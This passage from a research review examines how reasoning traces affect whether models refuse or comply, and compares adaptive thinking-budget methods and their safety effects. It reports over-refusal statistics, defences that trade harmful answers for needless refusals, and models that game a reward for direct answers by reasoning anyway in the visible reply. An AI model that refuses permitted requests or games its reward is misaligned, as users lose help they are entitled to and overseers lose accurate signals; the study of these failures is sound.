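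The trace may still be useful even when the outcome can be predicted early. A teacher can often guess which pupils will solve a problem, but the pupils still have to work it out. Ri and colleagues also point out that some requests are clear enough to need no deliberation, so they tested the trace more directly.

For each request they sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from each piece. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the disagreement among them is:

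disagreement = 4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin flips would average 0.875. With only the first 20% of the trace, the models averaged below 0.2, which corresponds to roughly 19 in 20 answers agreeing. Their answers disagreed even less when they were given more of the trace.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the trace mostly continues in a direction set at the start. Their disagreement measure alone doesn't quite establish this. If the model answers directly from the shortened trace, as it did in their separate test of thinking budgets, low disagreement shows that it answers consistently from each shortened trace, but not that it would give the same answer after the full trace. For example, a model could refuse every time after 20% of a trace and comply every time after all of it, and its disagreement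 would be zero at both points.

They compared thinking with no thinking by sampling 32 answers to each request in each mode and taking the majority outcome. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome in both modes, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Most decisions therefore do not depend on the trace, but a change in up to 30% of requests is still a large effect for anyone deploying a model.

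The researchers also looked for individual sentences that changed the outcome. Three other language models labelled every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the point before it and 100 from the point after it. The refusal rate did not change significantly for 71% to 92% of switches, usually because nearly all the answers already agreed.

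This suggests that the excuses Yong and Bach found in reasoning traces may often come after the outcome is settled, although such sentences can push a model's activations towards compliance. But among the switches that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction of the text, so real deliberation does happen, though rarely.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

In the same comparison, thinking did not clearly improve any of the four models on both harmful and harmless requests. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more when they thought, so they wrongly refused fewer harmless requests but gave more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B gave fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless requests. Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception when the researchers also counted small shifts. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning are not hybrid models,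 so the unfamiliar empty trace may have affected their results.

Longer traces also generally led to more compliance at intermediate budgets, except in GPT-OSS-20B. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little, although it made DeepSeek's distilled models much safer in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

Some evidence suggests that the right kind of thinking can make a model safer. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, found that reasoning traces leading to safe answers often contained a question about whether the request was harmful, while traces leading to unsafe answers almost never did. They built SafeRemind, a defence that inserts such questions when the model seems to be settling on how to respond. In DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, SafeRemind raised the share of HarmBench responses that Llama Guard rated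 safe from 45.0% to 90.5%.

Ri and colleagues used their own requests to retest SafeRemind and eight other defences. SafePath starts the trace with a sentence about safety. STAR-1 fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, while ThinkSafe fine-tunes it on safe traces the model wrote itself. RAPO adds RL that rewards a level of safety analysis suited to the risk. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests answered and the second is the percentage of harmless requests refused. Lower is better for both.

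| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| SafePath | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

None of the nine defences reduced both errors in any of the four models. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B answer far more harmful requests, perhaps because it replaced some of OpenAI's safety training. Defences that insert text into the reasoning trace made the trace switch sides less often in nearly every case, so they did not seem to produce more deliberation.

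Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one error for the other: models answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. A defence can still improve a model's judgement if the new refusals fall mainly on harmful requests. With RAPO, Qwen3-8B's harmful answers fell by 60% and its answers to harmless requests by 31%, so the extra refusals were fairly selective. With STAIR, another training method, the falls were 38% and 42%, no better than refusing at random. SafePath was worse than random in Phi-4-Reasoning, where harmful answers fell by a third and answers to harmless requests by more than half. Some defences therefore help some models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but they also make those models refuse more harmless requests than many users would accept.

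These error rates are also much higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose difficult prompts. On XSTest, an easier test of over-refusal, GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of harmless requests and Phi-4-Reasoning 11.1%.

### Models trained to reason about safety

The idea that thinking should make models safer has a practical basis. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before answering. The model first writes reasoning traces with the policy in its prompt, and developers select good ones. They then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on those traces, so that it has to recall the rules itself. Finally, they reinforce the behaviour with RL. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that its o1-preview and o1-mini models usually became harder to manipulate when they spent more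 computation on thinking, though not in every test.

Later results for OpenAI's open models partly support this. Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, only GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to apply safety policies in its reasoning trace, gave fewer harmful answers when it thought. Li and colleagues found that thinking made both GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.5-Air and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B safer against disguised requests, but made Qwen3 models and Huawei's openPangu less safe.

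Thinking helped more widely under the strongest adversarial pressure in Li and colleagues' study. Across all 32 models, the average share of unsafe responses was 5.8 percentage points lower in thinking mode, even though an unsafe reasoning trace counted against a model. Most Qwen3 models also benefited, so thinking can make the same model less safe on ordinary harmful requests but safer under heavy attack. The overall average is rough evidence because many of the 32 models have only one mode, so the thinking and non-thinking groups contain different models.

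The clearest improvements on both errors come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, compares four Claude models in default mode and with extended thinking. The standard test has about 6,000 handwritten prompts. An experimental, harder test has 70,000 harmful requests with less obvious intent and 70,000 harmless ones, many with elaborate justifications. The table gives error rates in percent, with default mode first. Anthropic reports rates of harmless responses, which are converted here to rates of harmful ones.

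| Model | Harmful responses, standard | Over-refusal, standard | Harmful responses, harder | Over-refusal, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.80 → 0.56 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.74 → 0.93 | 0.87 → 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63 → 1.47 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 1.56 → 1.65 | 11.69 → 5.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.55 → 1.05 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.95 → 1.81 | 7.15 → 4.87 |

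Thinking reduced the error in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 improved in all four of its comparisons. With thinking, Sonnet 4.5 refused less than half as many harmless requests on the harder test, while its harmful responses hardly changed, so it became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues did not find this improvement in their models.

According to Anthropic's explanation of Sonnet 4.5's over-refusals, the model often treated a long justification as a sign of deception. For example, it declined to list common symptoms of chemical exposure for someone who described a hospital presentation in great detail. Thinking might help a model separate the question from its elaborate framing, and so refuse less often, although Anthropic did not test this.

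Thinking may not help every Claude model. With thinking, Haiku 4.5 over-refused less on the harder test, but its harmful responses nearly doubled, an increase of about 600 in 70,000 requests. It became more willing to answer in general, much as Qwen3-8B did. All these figures come from single messages that Anthropic wrote or generated, and errors are so rare that most of the absolute differences are small.

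Later Claude models have kept both errors low. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These rates describe the finished model's overall behaviour, so they don't show how much thinking contributed.

### What decides the direction

Safety training seems to matter more than the number of thinking tokens. If a model has learned to check requests against a policy in its trace, extra thinking gives it another chance to refuse. Thinking may instead lead a model trained mostly on traces from mathematics and similar problems to treat a harmful request as another problem to solve. This fits the contrast between GPT-OSS and Qwen3, but those models differ in many other ways. Training copies of one model with and without safety reasoning, then testing each with thinking on and off,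 would isolate the effect.

The effect of thinking also depends on the kind of request. If a model would immediately refuse an obviously harmful request, thinking can only preserve that refusal or undo it. When the harm is disguised, or a harmless request looks suspicious, the immediate answer is more likely to be wrong, so thinking has more opportunity to improve it. It doesn't always do so. The Qwen3 models answered about a third of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak without thinking, and even more with it.

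An empty trace is not a safe default for every model. It would probably make Qwen3-32B refuse more harmful requests, but it would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuse more than twice as many harmless ones on Anthropic's harder test. Before choosing a mode, developers need to measure how often their model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, both with and without thinking.

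## How does a model decide how long to think?

An adaptive system can answer an easy question at once and use thousands of tokens on a hard one. To do that, it has to estimate how much thinking will help before it starts. Some methods leave the choice of how long to think to the user or a fixed rule. Others train the model to choose, or give the choice to separate software. Researchers have developed nearly all of these methods on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

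### The allocation problem

Let Q(x, b) be the expected quality of the answer to request x with a thinking budget of b tokens, and let p be the price of a token in the same units as quality. The best budget for x is the b that maximizes:

Q(x, b) − p × b

In an invented example, a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions with these accuracies:

| Tokens of thinking | Easy questions | Hard questions |
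|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 70% |

If every question gets 1,000 tokens, the model is right 68% of the time. If the easy questions get none and the hard ones get 2,000, it is right 80% of the time with the same total number of tokens. Giving every question 2,000 tokens doubles that total and raises accuracy only to 81%. The formula gives easy questions 0 tokens and hard ones 2,000 whenever the penalty per 1,000 tokens is between 1 and 25 points, because another 1,000 tokens adds 1 point on an easy question and 25 on a hard one.

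All of this gain depends on telling easy questions from hard ones. If the system misjudges a share e of each kind, its accuracy is 80 − 24 × e. With a quarter misjudged, accuracy is 74%, and a system that guesses at random gets 68%, the same as the uniform budget. Treating an easy question as hard wastes 2,000 tokens, while treating a hard question as easy lowers accuracy on it by 50 points. A system that is unsure should therefore treat the question as hard, unless tokens are very expensive.

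### Stopping or extending the trace by force

The simplest control is software that monitors the reasoning trace. In the version that *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls budget forcing, the software ends the trace at a set limit, or adds "Wait" when the model tries to stop too soon. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then found the third after the software made it continue.

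Extending traces this way raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 questions to 17. The gains levelled off by six extensions, and too many extensions made the model loop. "Wait" did better than "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word, by only one AIME question. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced the word with a specially trained token, which improved on "Wait" where "Wait" already helped and made no significant difference elsewhere.

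A forced stop has to leave enough tokens for the answer. In *DART*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a limit of 2,000 tokens for its trace and answer together. It ran out of tokens on 86% of the MATH500 problems they tested and got 13.5% right. With 32,000 tokens, it almost never ran out and got 72.0% right. A tight combined limit can therefore make thinking look much worse than it is.

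*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) avoided most of this problem by cutting off only the reasoning trace, at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens within a total of 32,000. Most models improved sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. Qwen3-8B and two others did better with a well-chosen limit than when they stopped on their own. Further thinking made some models worse on some tasks, and no single limit suited every model.

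### Training a model to keep to a length

Asking for a thinking length in the prompt is much less reliable than enforcing it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 tokens on school word problems when asked to think for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was the same either way.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used RL to teach a model to obey such requests. They started with a 1.5B reasoning model and 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. To each problem they added the sentence "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The model made several attempts, and each attempt earned:

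reward = C − 0.0003 × |N − n|

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of tokens the model wrote. If the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,000 tokens earns 1 and a correct response of 2,000 earns 0.7. A wrong response of exactly the right length earns 0, which is less than a correct response earns unless the correct one is over 3,300 tokens off target.

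After 700 training steps, they trained the model for another 120 with a second reward, which treats N as a maximum:

reward = C × clip(α × (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1, and α sets how fast the reward changes with length. A correct answer at the limit gets 0.5. Shorter correct answers get more, and longer ones get less. The penalty is gradual because a hard cutoff would give every overlong attempt zero, and the model would learn little from that.

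At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same starting model did when s1's method forced it to stop, often in the middle of a step. Average lengths were within about 3% of the target on mathematics but 20% to 40% off on other subjects. These averages cover whole test sets, so responses that were too long and too short partly cancel out.

L1 mainly solves the problem of getting a model to keep to a requested length, but someone still has to choose that length. The version trained to hit an exact length spends the same number of tokens on every question. The version trained with a maximum can stop early on easy questions, and it matched the accuracy of a similar model trained without length targets.

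### Budget tiers

In *SABER*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced exact lengths with four modes: no thinking, fast, core and deep. They recorded how many thinking tokens the original model used on each training question. If it solved the question with up to 4,096 tokens, they set a target of 128. If it needed between 4,096 and 16,384, they set a target of 4,096, and if it needed more than 16,384, they set no limit. Questions the model had failed kept their original tier or had no limit, so that training would not penalize long thinking on questions the model already had trouble solving.

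During RL, a correct answer added 1 to the reward, and a trace longer than its target subtracted 0.4. To stop the model from cutting its traces to almost nothing, a second penalty of 0.4 applied to traces less than a fifth as long as the original model's, or more than 1.2 times as long. The two penalties conflict for many questions. If the original trace had 2,000 tokens and the target is 128, a trace needs at least 400 tokens to avoid the second penalty, which puts it over the target, so a trace of any length loses at least 0.4.

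That may help explain why the fast mode still uses so many tokens. In the 1.5B model it averaged 2,899 tokens on MATH500, although its training prompts asked for fewer than 128. The original model averaged far more, at 8,042, and accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.4%. In the 7B model, the fast mode averaged 1,563 tokens, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 86.5%. Training on examples without thinking helped the no-thinking mode. With thinking off, the 1.5B model scored 76.3% on MATH500, but only 61.4% when trained without those examples.

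The paper also lists results for L1's maximum-length model that look very different from those in the L1 paper. On a set of competition problems, the model averaged 1,533 tokens with a 512-token limit and 1,545 with a 3,600-token limit. Aggarwal and Welleck report short responses averaging 541 tokens on problems from the same collection. The prompts or settings may differ, but trained length control evidently does not carry over to every test setup.

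### Learning to label questions as easy or hard

In SABER, the user picks the mode. *AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained chat models to pick it themselves by starting each response with the tag "[Easy]" or "[Hard]". The models first learned from 8,000 examples, half of them short solutions tagged easy and half long DeepSeek-R1 traces tagged hard. In the RL stage, a model made 16 attempts at each question, and the question counted as easy if more than 62.5% of them were correct. Each attempt was rewarded for a correct answer and the right tag, and attempts tagged easy were also rewarded for being short.

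This definition makes difficulty relative to the model, which is necessary for deciding how long it should think. The model did not learn to judge difficulty this way from the first stage alone. The 7B model called 82% of AIME 2024 questions easy before RL and 1% afterwards. On MATH500, the share it called easy fell from 99% to 76%.

Forcing one tag on every question tests whether letting the model choose the tag improves accuracy. On MATH500, the 7B model got 70.8% right when forced to use the easy tag, 71.2% with the hard tag and 74.0% when it chose. The 14B model scored 75.4%, 74.4% and 79.2%. So the models matched questions to modes with some success. On AIME and GSM8K, they gave nearly every question the same tag, so those tests show little about how well they choose tags for individual questions.

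The largest saving that Huang and colleagues report is less impressive, because on easy questions their method mostly removed tokens that reasoning training had added. They report responses up to 91% shorter than those of a model trained by SFT and RL on long traces. That figure comes from GSM8K, where their 7B model averaged 349 tokens and scored 90.98%. Its parent chat model, which had no reasoning training, averaged 273 tokens and scored 91.58%.

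### Learning whether to think at all

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, reduced the decision to a single token. A model that writes the end-of-thinking marker first has chosen to answer directly, and any other first token starts a trace. The training goal is to answer directly as often as possible without letting average accuracy fall below the original model's. The researchers turned this constraint into a score for each attempt:

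score = δ × D + R − R₀

D is 1 if the model answered directly and 0 if it thought, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R₀ is the original model's average accuracy on that question. The bonus δ was 0.05 in the main experiments. Training favours a direct answer when accuracy without thinking is less than 5 points below both accuracy with thinking and the original model's accuracy. In the invented example, where 2,000 tokens of thinking raise accuracy by 2 points on easy questions and 50 on hard ones, the model would learn to answer the easy questions directly and think about the hard ones.

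The model loses the same bonus whether its reasoning trace is 500 tokens long or 10,000, so the score doesn't directly reward keeping a trace short once the model has started it.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The original model answers every training question several times, which gives R₀.
2. The model being trained makes 16 attempts at each question. The software forces half of them to begin with the end-of-thinking marker and half with an ordinary opening word such as "Alright".
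3. Each attempt gets its score.
4. RL makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely, including the first token.

The second step is essential because a reasoning model almost never skips its trace. Without forced examples of direct answers, it would never find out that they can succeed. These are the results for DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model:

| Test | Accuracy, always thinking | Accuracy, never thinking | Accuracy, AdaptThink | Answered directly | Tokens, always thinking → AdaptThink |
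|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 69.8% | 83.1% | 86.9% | 978 → 480 |
| MATH500 | 80.6% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 76.8% | 4,887 → 1,782 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 14.0% | 31.0% | 40.4% | 12,073 → 6,679 |

On average, responses became 53% shorter and accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The choice of mode probably explains more of the shortening than of the accuracy gain, because the model also trained on mathematics throughout. Another RL method in the same comparison, which always thinks but penalizes length, gained 2.0 points and shortened responses by 25%. AdaptThink gained 5.5 points and shortened responses by 33% with δ at zero, but lost half a point and shortened them by 65% with δ at 0.1. A developer can raise δ to get shorter responses with lower accuracy, but has to retrain the model to change it.

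All these methods choose a mode before the trace begins, but a model can also learn when to stop. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues) subtracts a penalty equal to the share of the response that comes after the first correct answer. If the right answer first appears at token 1,200 of 2,000, the penalty is 0.4. Correcting an earlier wrong answer adds no penalty. Across seven tests, one version of the method shortened Qwen3-32B's responses by 40%, and average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%.

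### Routing by agreement between drafts

An outside router can decide how long a model thinks without any training. Lee and colleagues' DART has a hybrid model write two draft answers to each question with thinking off. If the final answers match, DART returns that answer. If they differ, it turns thinking on and sets a thinking budget based on the model's uncertainty while writing the drafts.

It measures this uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. For one position in a draft:

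entropy = −Σ P(x) · ln P(x)

DART averages the entropy over all positions in both drafts and looks up how many thinking tokens the model used on earlier questions with similar entropy. It sets the budget at 1.5 times that number to leave a margin. When the trace reaches the budget, the software ends it and prompts the model for the answer in a separate step.

The table shows the main mathematics results for Qwen3-8B. OlympiadBench is a set of harder competition problems, and the savings calculation includes drafts, traces and answers.

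| Test | Never thinking | Always thinking | DART | Answered from drafts | Total tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 78.0% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench | 49.8% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 52.1% | 9% |

Neither difference between DART and always thinking is statistically significant, so DART did about as well in less time. On MATH500, its average response took 29.5 seconds instead of 67.6. The saving almost disappears on the harder set, where nearly half the questions need two drafts and a trace.

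Agreement between drafts tracked difficulty fairly well, falling from 98% on the easiest MATH500 problems to 60% on the hardest. But two drafts can make the same mistake, and in 36 of DART's 59 errors on MATH500, the drafts agreed on a wrong answer. These are the more serious allocation errors, because the model did no thinking on questions that needed it.

Multiple-choice questions make such errors much more likely. If a model picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, two drafts will agree on it 36% of the time by chance. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, agreement between drafts had almost no correlation with whether the model would answer correctly after thinking. Lee and colleagues therefore exclude multiple-choice tests from DART's scope. Free-form requests such as letters and essays pose a different problem, because they have no short answer to compare.

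DART's largest gains, up to 22.5 points, were on programming problems, where the router compared drafts by running them against the same tests that later graded the answer. A draft it accepted was therefore always correct. When the router could use only half of each problem's tests, accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points, but most users couldn't supply even that many tests with a request.

Other routers use a separate model to judge the question. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) tested a 7B model that sent each question to either a small reasoning model or a small chat model. On AIME 2024, it sent fewer than half of the questions to the reasoning model, and the system solved 16.7% of the full set, compared with 28.0% when the reasoning model answered everything. The router may have judged the questions by its own abilities, with no information about how weak the answering model was. The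 same router worked well on GSM8K, where few questions need a reasoning trace.

### Collapse into one mode

A model that learns to choose between two modes can end up always choosing the same one. Fang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to begin each response with a special token for either a short answer or a long reasoning trace. A correct short answer received a slightly higher reward than a correct long one. With ordinary RL, the number of long responses fell below 10 within 120 training steps, and the model gave short answers to easy and hard questions alike.

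The cause was that the training method averages over all tokens in a response, so the one token that selects the mode has a weight of about 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token response and 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token response. If both responses are correct, training pushes the model ten times as strongly towards the short mode as towards the long one.

Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the mode token a constant weight of 0.001, whatever the length of the response. The trained model, Thinkless, then wrote long traces for 13% of GSM8K questions, 52% of MATH500 and all of AIME 2024. Its accuracy was within a point of the original reasoning model's on GSM8K and AIME but 4 points lower on MATH500. A weight of 0.5 made the model settle on modes before its short answers had had time to improve.

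Length penalties can cause a similar failure within a single mode. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that they often make accuracy collapse early in training as responses shrink. One remedy it describes is to apply the penalty only to questions the model already answers correctly often enough.

A model can also choose the direct mode and think anyway. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes earlier work in which models received the higher reward for direct answers while reasoning at length in the visible response. Some developers cap the length of direct answers to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues checked AdaptThink for this behavior by counting direct answers that contained words such as "Wait". The share of such answers rose from 0.9% to 4.2% in the 7B model. That is small, but a word search would miss reasoning phrased in other ways.

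Even when RL rewards only correct answers, it can make a hybrid model's non-thinking mode more like its thinking mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that when a hybrid model trains with thinking off, the attempts that RL reinforces look more like thinking than the ones it penalizes. A single training step measurably moved the model towards its thinking mode. *Path-Lock Expert* separates the modes by giving each some weights of its own, which made direct answers shorter and more accurate.

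### Controls in current models

Companies offer several of these controls, but settings with similar names can work differently. Qwen3's token budget forces the model to stop thinking, as s1's does. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that the effort levels of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models change the instructions in the prompt. Comparing low and high effort therefore does not isolate the effect of the number of thinking tokens.

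A higher setting does not always produce more thinking. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller one. The limits had little effect because the model rarely came near them. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting had almost no effect on the length of reasoning traces for arithmetic and only a modest effect for logic problems. Developers who rely on an effort setting therefore need to measure what it does on their own requests.

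Developers disclose different amounts about how their models decide how long to think. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a router in ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard. It learned from signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. Anthropic leaves the choice to Claude and describes the effort setting as soft guidance, but that description does not explain how Claude judges a request's difficulty.

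The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the South Korean company Naver, describes a full training method. Naver added "Think for maximum N tokens" to training questions, with N set to one of five values from 1,024 to 16,384. It then trained the model with L1's two rewards, using the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and the maximum-length reward for about 100. The user or developer still supplies N, and the model learns only how to work within it.

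## Do adaptive budgets restore safety and general ability?

Adaptive methods clearly save tokens, but few researchers have tested whether they restore refusals, exact instruction following or general ability. The existing safety results conflict. One method made two small reasoning models less harmful, while another made Qwen3-8B more harmful. This is probably because most of these methods set the budget by how hard a request is to answer, which is a poor guide to how risky it is.

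### Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning

A reasoning model sometimes starts reasoning again in its visible answer after a prompt marks its thinking as finished. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that this happened in 42.6% of attempts at AIME 2024 problems but only 9.4% of attempts at the easier MATH500. The model could therefore partly distinguish which problems needed more reasoning, but it often failed to resume when it should have. Its accuracy on AIME was 16.9 points lower than with full thinking.

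Their method, Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning (ASRR), uses RL to sharpen this judgement. Every training problem comes with a sentence stating that thinking has finished, and the model either answers at once or resumes reasoning. Each attempt earns:

reward = C − α × clip((L − L₀) ÷ 2,048, 0, 1)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the attempt's length, and L₀ is the length of the shortest correct attempt in the same group. The penalty weight α is zero until the group's accuracy reaches a threshold, which was 100% in the main experiments, and its maximum is 0.5. If every attempt is correct and the shortest has 300 tokens, an attempt with 1,324 tokens earns 0.75. If even one attempt is wrong, all the correct ones earn 1, whatever their length, so the model is pushed to be brief only on problems it gets right on every attempt.

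The table compares ASRR with the original distilled models and with plain RL on correct answers. Accuracy and length are averages over five math tests. The last two columns give the share of harmless responses on two sets of safety questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 60.8% | 9,508 | 72.1% | 61.1% |
| 1.5B, plain RL | 68.7% | 5,087 | 70.1% | 61.7% |
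| 1.5B, ASRR | 67.5% | 3,434 | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| 7B, original | 75.2% | 7,052 | 81.5% | 89.3% |
| 7B, plain RL | 77.0% | 6,853 | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| 7B, ASRR | 76.7% | 5,142 | 91.8% | 96.8% |

Compared with plain RL, ASRR shortened responses by 32.5% in the smaller model and 25% in the larger one, with little change in accuracy. The reduction came mostly from easy questions. The 7B model used 86% fewer tokens on school word problems and 8% fewer on AIME. It resumed reasoning on 81.5% of AIME problems and 0.3% of the word problems.

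The safety gains are large, especially since the rewards covered only correctness and length. But they may owe little to adjusting reasoning for each request. Zhang and colleagues credit the model's selective use of reasoning, but they give no safety results for the same models with thinking turned off. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, an empty trace alone had made nearly all of these models' StrongREJECT responses safe. If the ASRR models rarely resume reasoning outside hard mathematics, their safety gain could also come from the empty trace. Counting how often they resumed reasoning on the safety questions would show whether it does.

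The results also don't show whether the models began refusing harmless requests, because both sets measure only harm. They can't show that refusals returned either, because both models started as base models.

### Fewer tokens, more harm

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested Thinkless, which picks a short or long response, and L1, which keeps to a requested length. Others had judged these two methods mainly on mathematics. They compared each trained model with the model it started from. HarmBench scores are the share of 400 harmful requests that received a response Llama Guard rated safe. MMLU-ProX is MMLU-Pro in 29 languages, and FaithEval tests whether a model points out that a text does not contain the answer to a question. The L1 rows show the version trained to hit an exact length.

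| Starting model | Method | HarmBench | MMLU-ProX | FaithEval | Tokens on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 18.3 → 15.3 | 20.6 → 19.8 | 53.2 → 36.4 | 552 → 769 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 | 21.5 → 20.3 | 26.2 → 25.7 | 51.0 → 34.6 | 655 → 643 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 | 30.5 → 29.0 | 35.5 → 39.7 | 60.2 → 56.4 | 738 → 633 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 68.8 → 58.8 | 65.9 → 68.2 | 75.8 → 79.0 | 682 → 553 |

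The clearest loss is in Qwen3-8B, where L1 made about 40 more of the 400 responses unsafe. The model also completed more harmful tasks in a test with tools (61.7%, up from 55.5%), but it improved on multilingual questions and on FaithEval. The falls on HarmBench in the other three rows are small enough to be due to chance, but both 1.5B models became much more likely to invent an answer that the text did not support.

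Thinkless also wrote 39% more than its starting model on harmful requests, so its training to use fewer tokens on mathematics evidently did not carry over to them.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the extra training may overwrite safety behaviour in the weights, or that shorter traces leave the model less room to notice harm. Neither explanation covers all their results. When they added "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's instructions without changing its weights, its HarmBench score fell to 63.0, even though its responses on that benchmark grew to 880 tokens.

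ASRR and L1 both shortened responses, but ASRR made models safer while L1 made a model less safe. A developer therefore can't infer anything about refusals from the number of tokens saved.

Safety results appear to exist for only three of eight methods that set the amount of thinking by problem difficulty or by a requested length. The eight are L1, SABER, AdaCtrl, AdaptThink, DART, Thinkless, ASRR and the penalty on redundant text in *Correct, Concise and Complete*. The ASRR paper reports safety tests of its own method, and Zeng and colleagues tested L1 and Thinkless. At least L1, Thinkless and DART have some results on general knowledge. None of the eight appears to have a published test of over-refusal or exact instruction following.

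The closest evidence on instruction following comes from simpler controls than adaptive budgets, and it is mixed. The classifier in *When Thinking Fails* rarely did better than leaving reasoning off. The modes that Zhao and colleagues set by hand raised IFEval scores in some models and lowered them in others.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines another general skill, inferring what other people know or believe. It reports that long reasoning was associated with failure and that limiting thinking tokens helped. Models performed best when their reasoning was moderate and varied with the task. This result is encouraging for adaptive budgets, but it covers only one narrow kind of question.

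### Difficulty and risk

Setting a budget by difficulty addresses how much thinking will improve the answer, but for a harmful request, the model must first decide whether to answer at all. The invented requests below show how difficulty can fail to indicate whether a model should answer.

| Request | Difficulty of answering | Risk | Useful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 6? | Low | None | None |
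| Solve this olympiad problem | High | None | Thousands of tokens |
| Write an email that tricks my grandmother into sending her bank password | Low | Plain | Little or none |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | Low | Ambiguous | A brief check of likely purposes |

A difficulty-based system would treat the last two requests like the arithmetic and answer all three immediately. That may be fine for the email, if the model's immediate reaction is to refuse. But the question about cleaning products needs some thought, because most people who ask it want to avoid an accident. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes two ways to fail on such requests. A model that avoids all reasoning about safety may refuse needlessly, while one that explores without any control may help someone cause harm.

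Difficulty-based training also depends on answers that a program can check. A request for advice about chemicals has no such answer, so this training can't teach the model when thinking would improve its judgement about harm.

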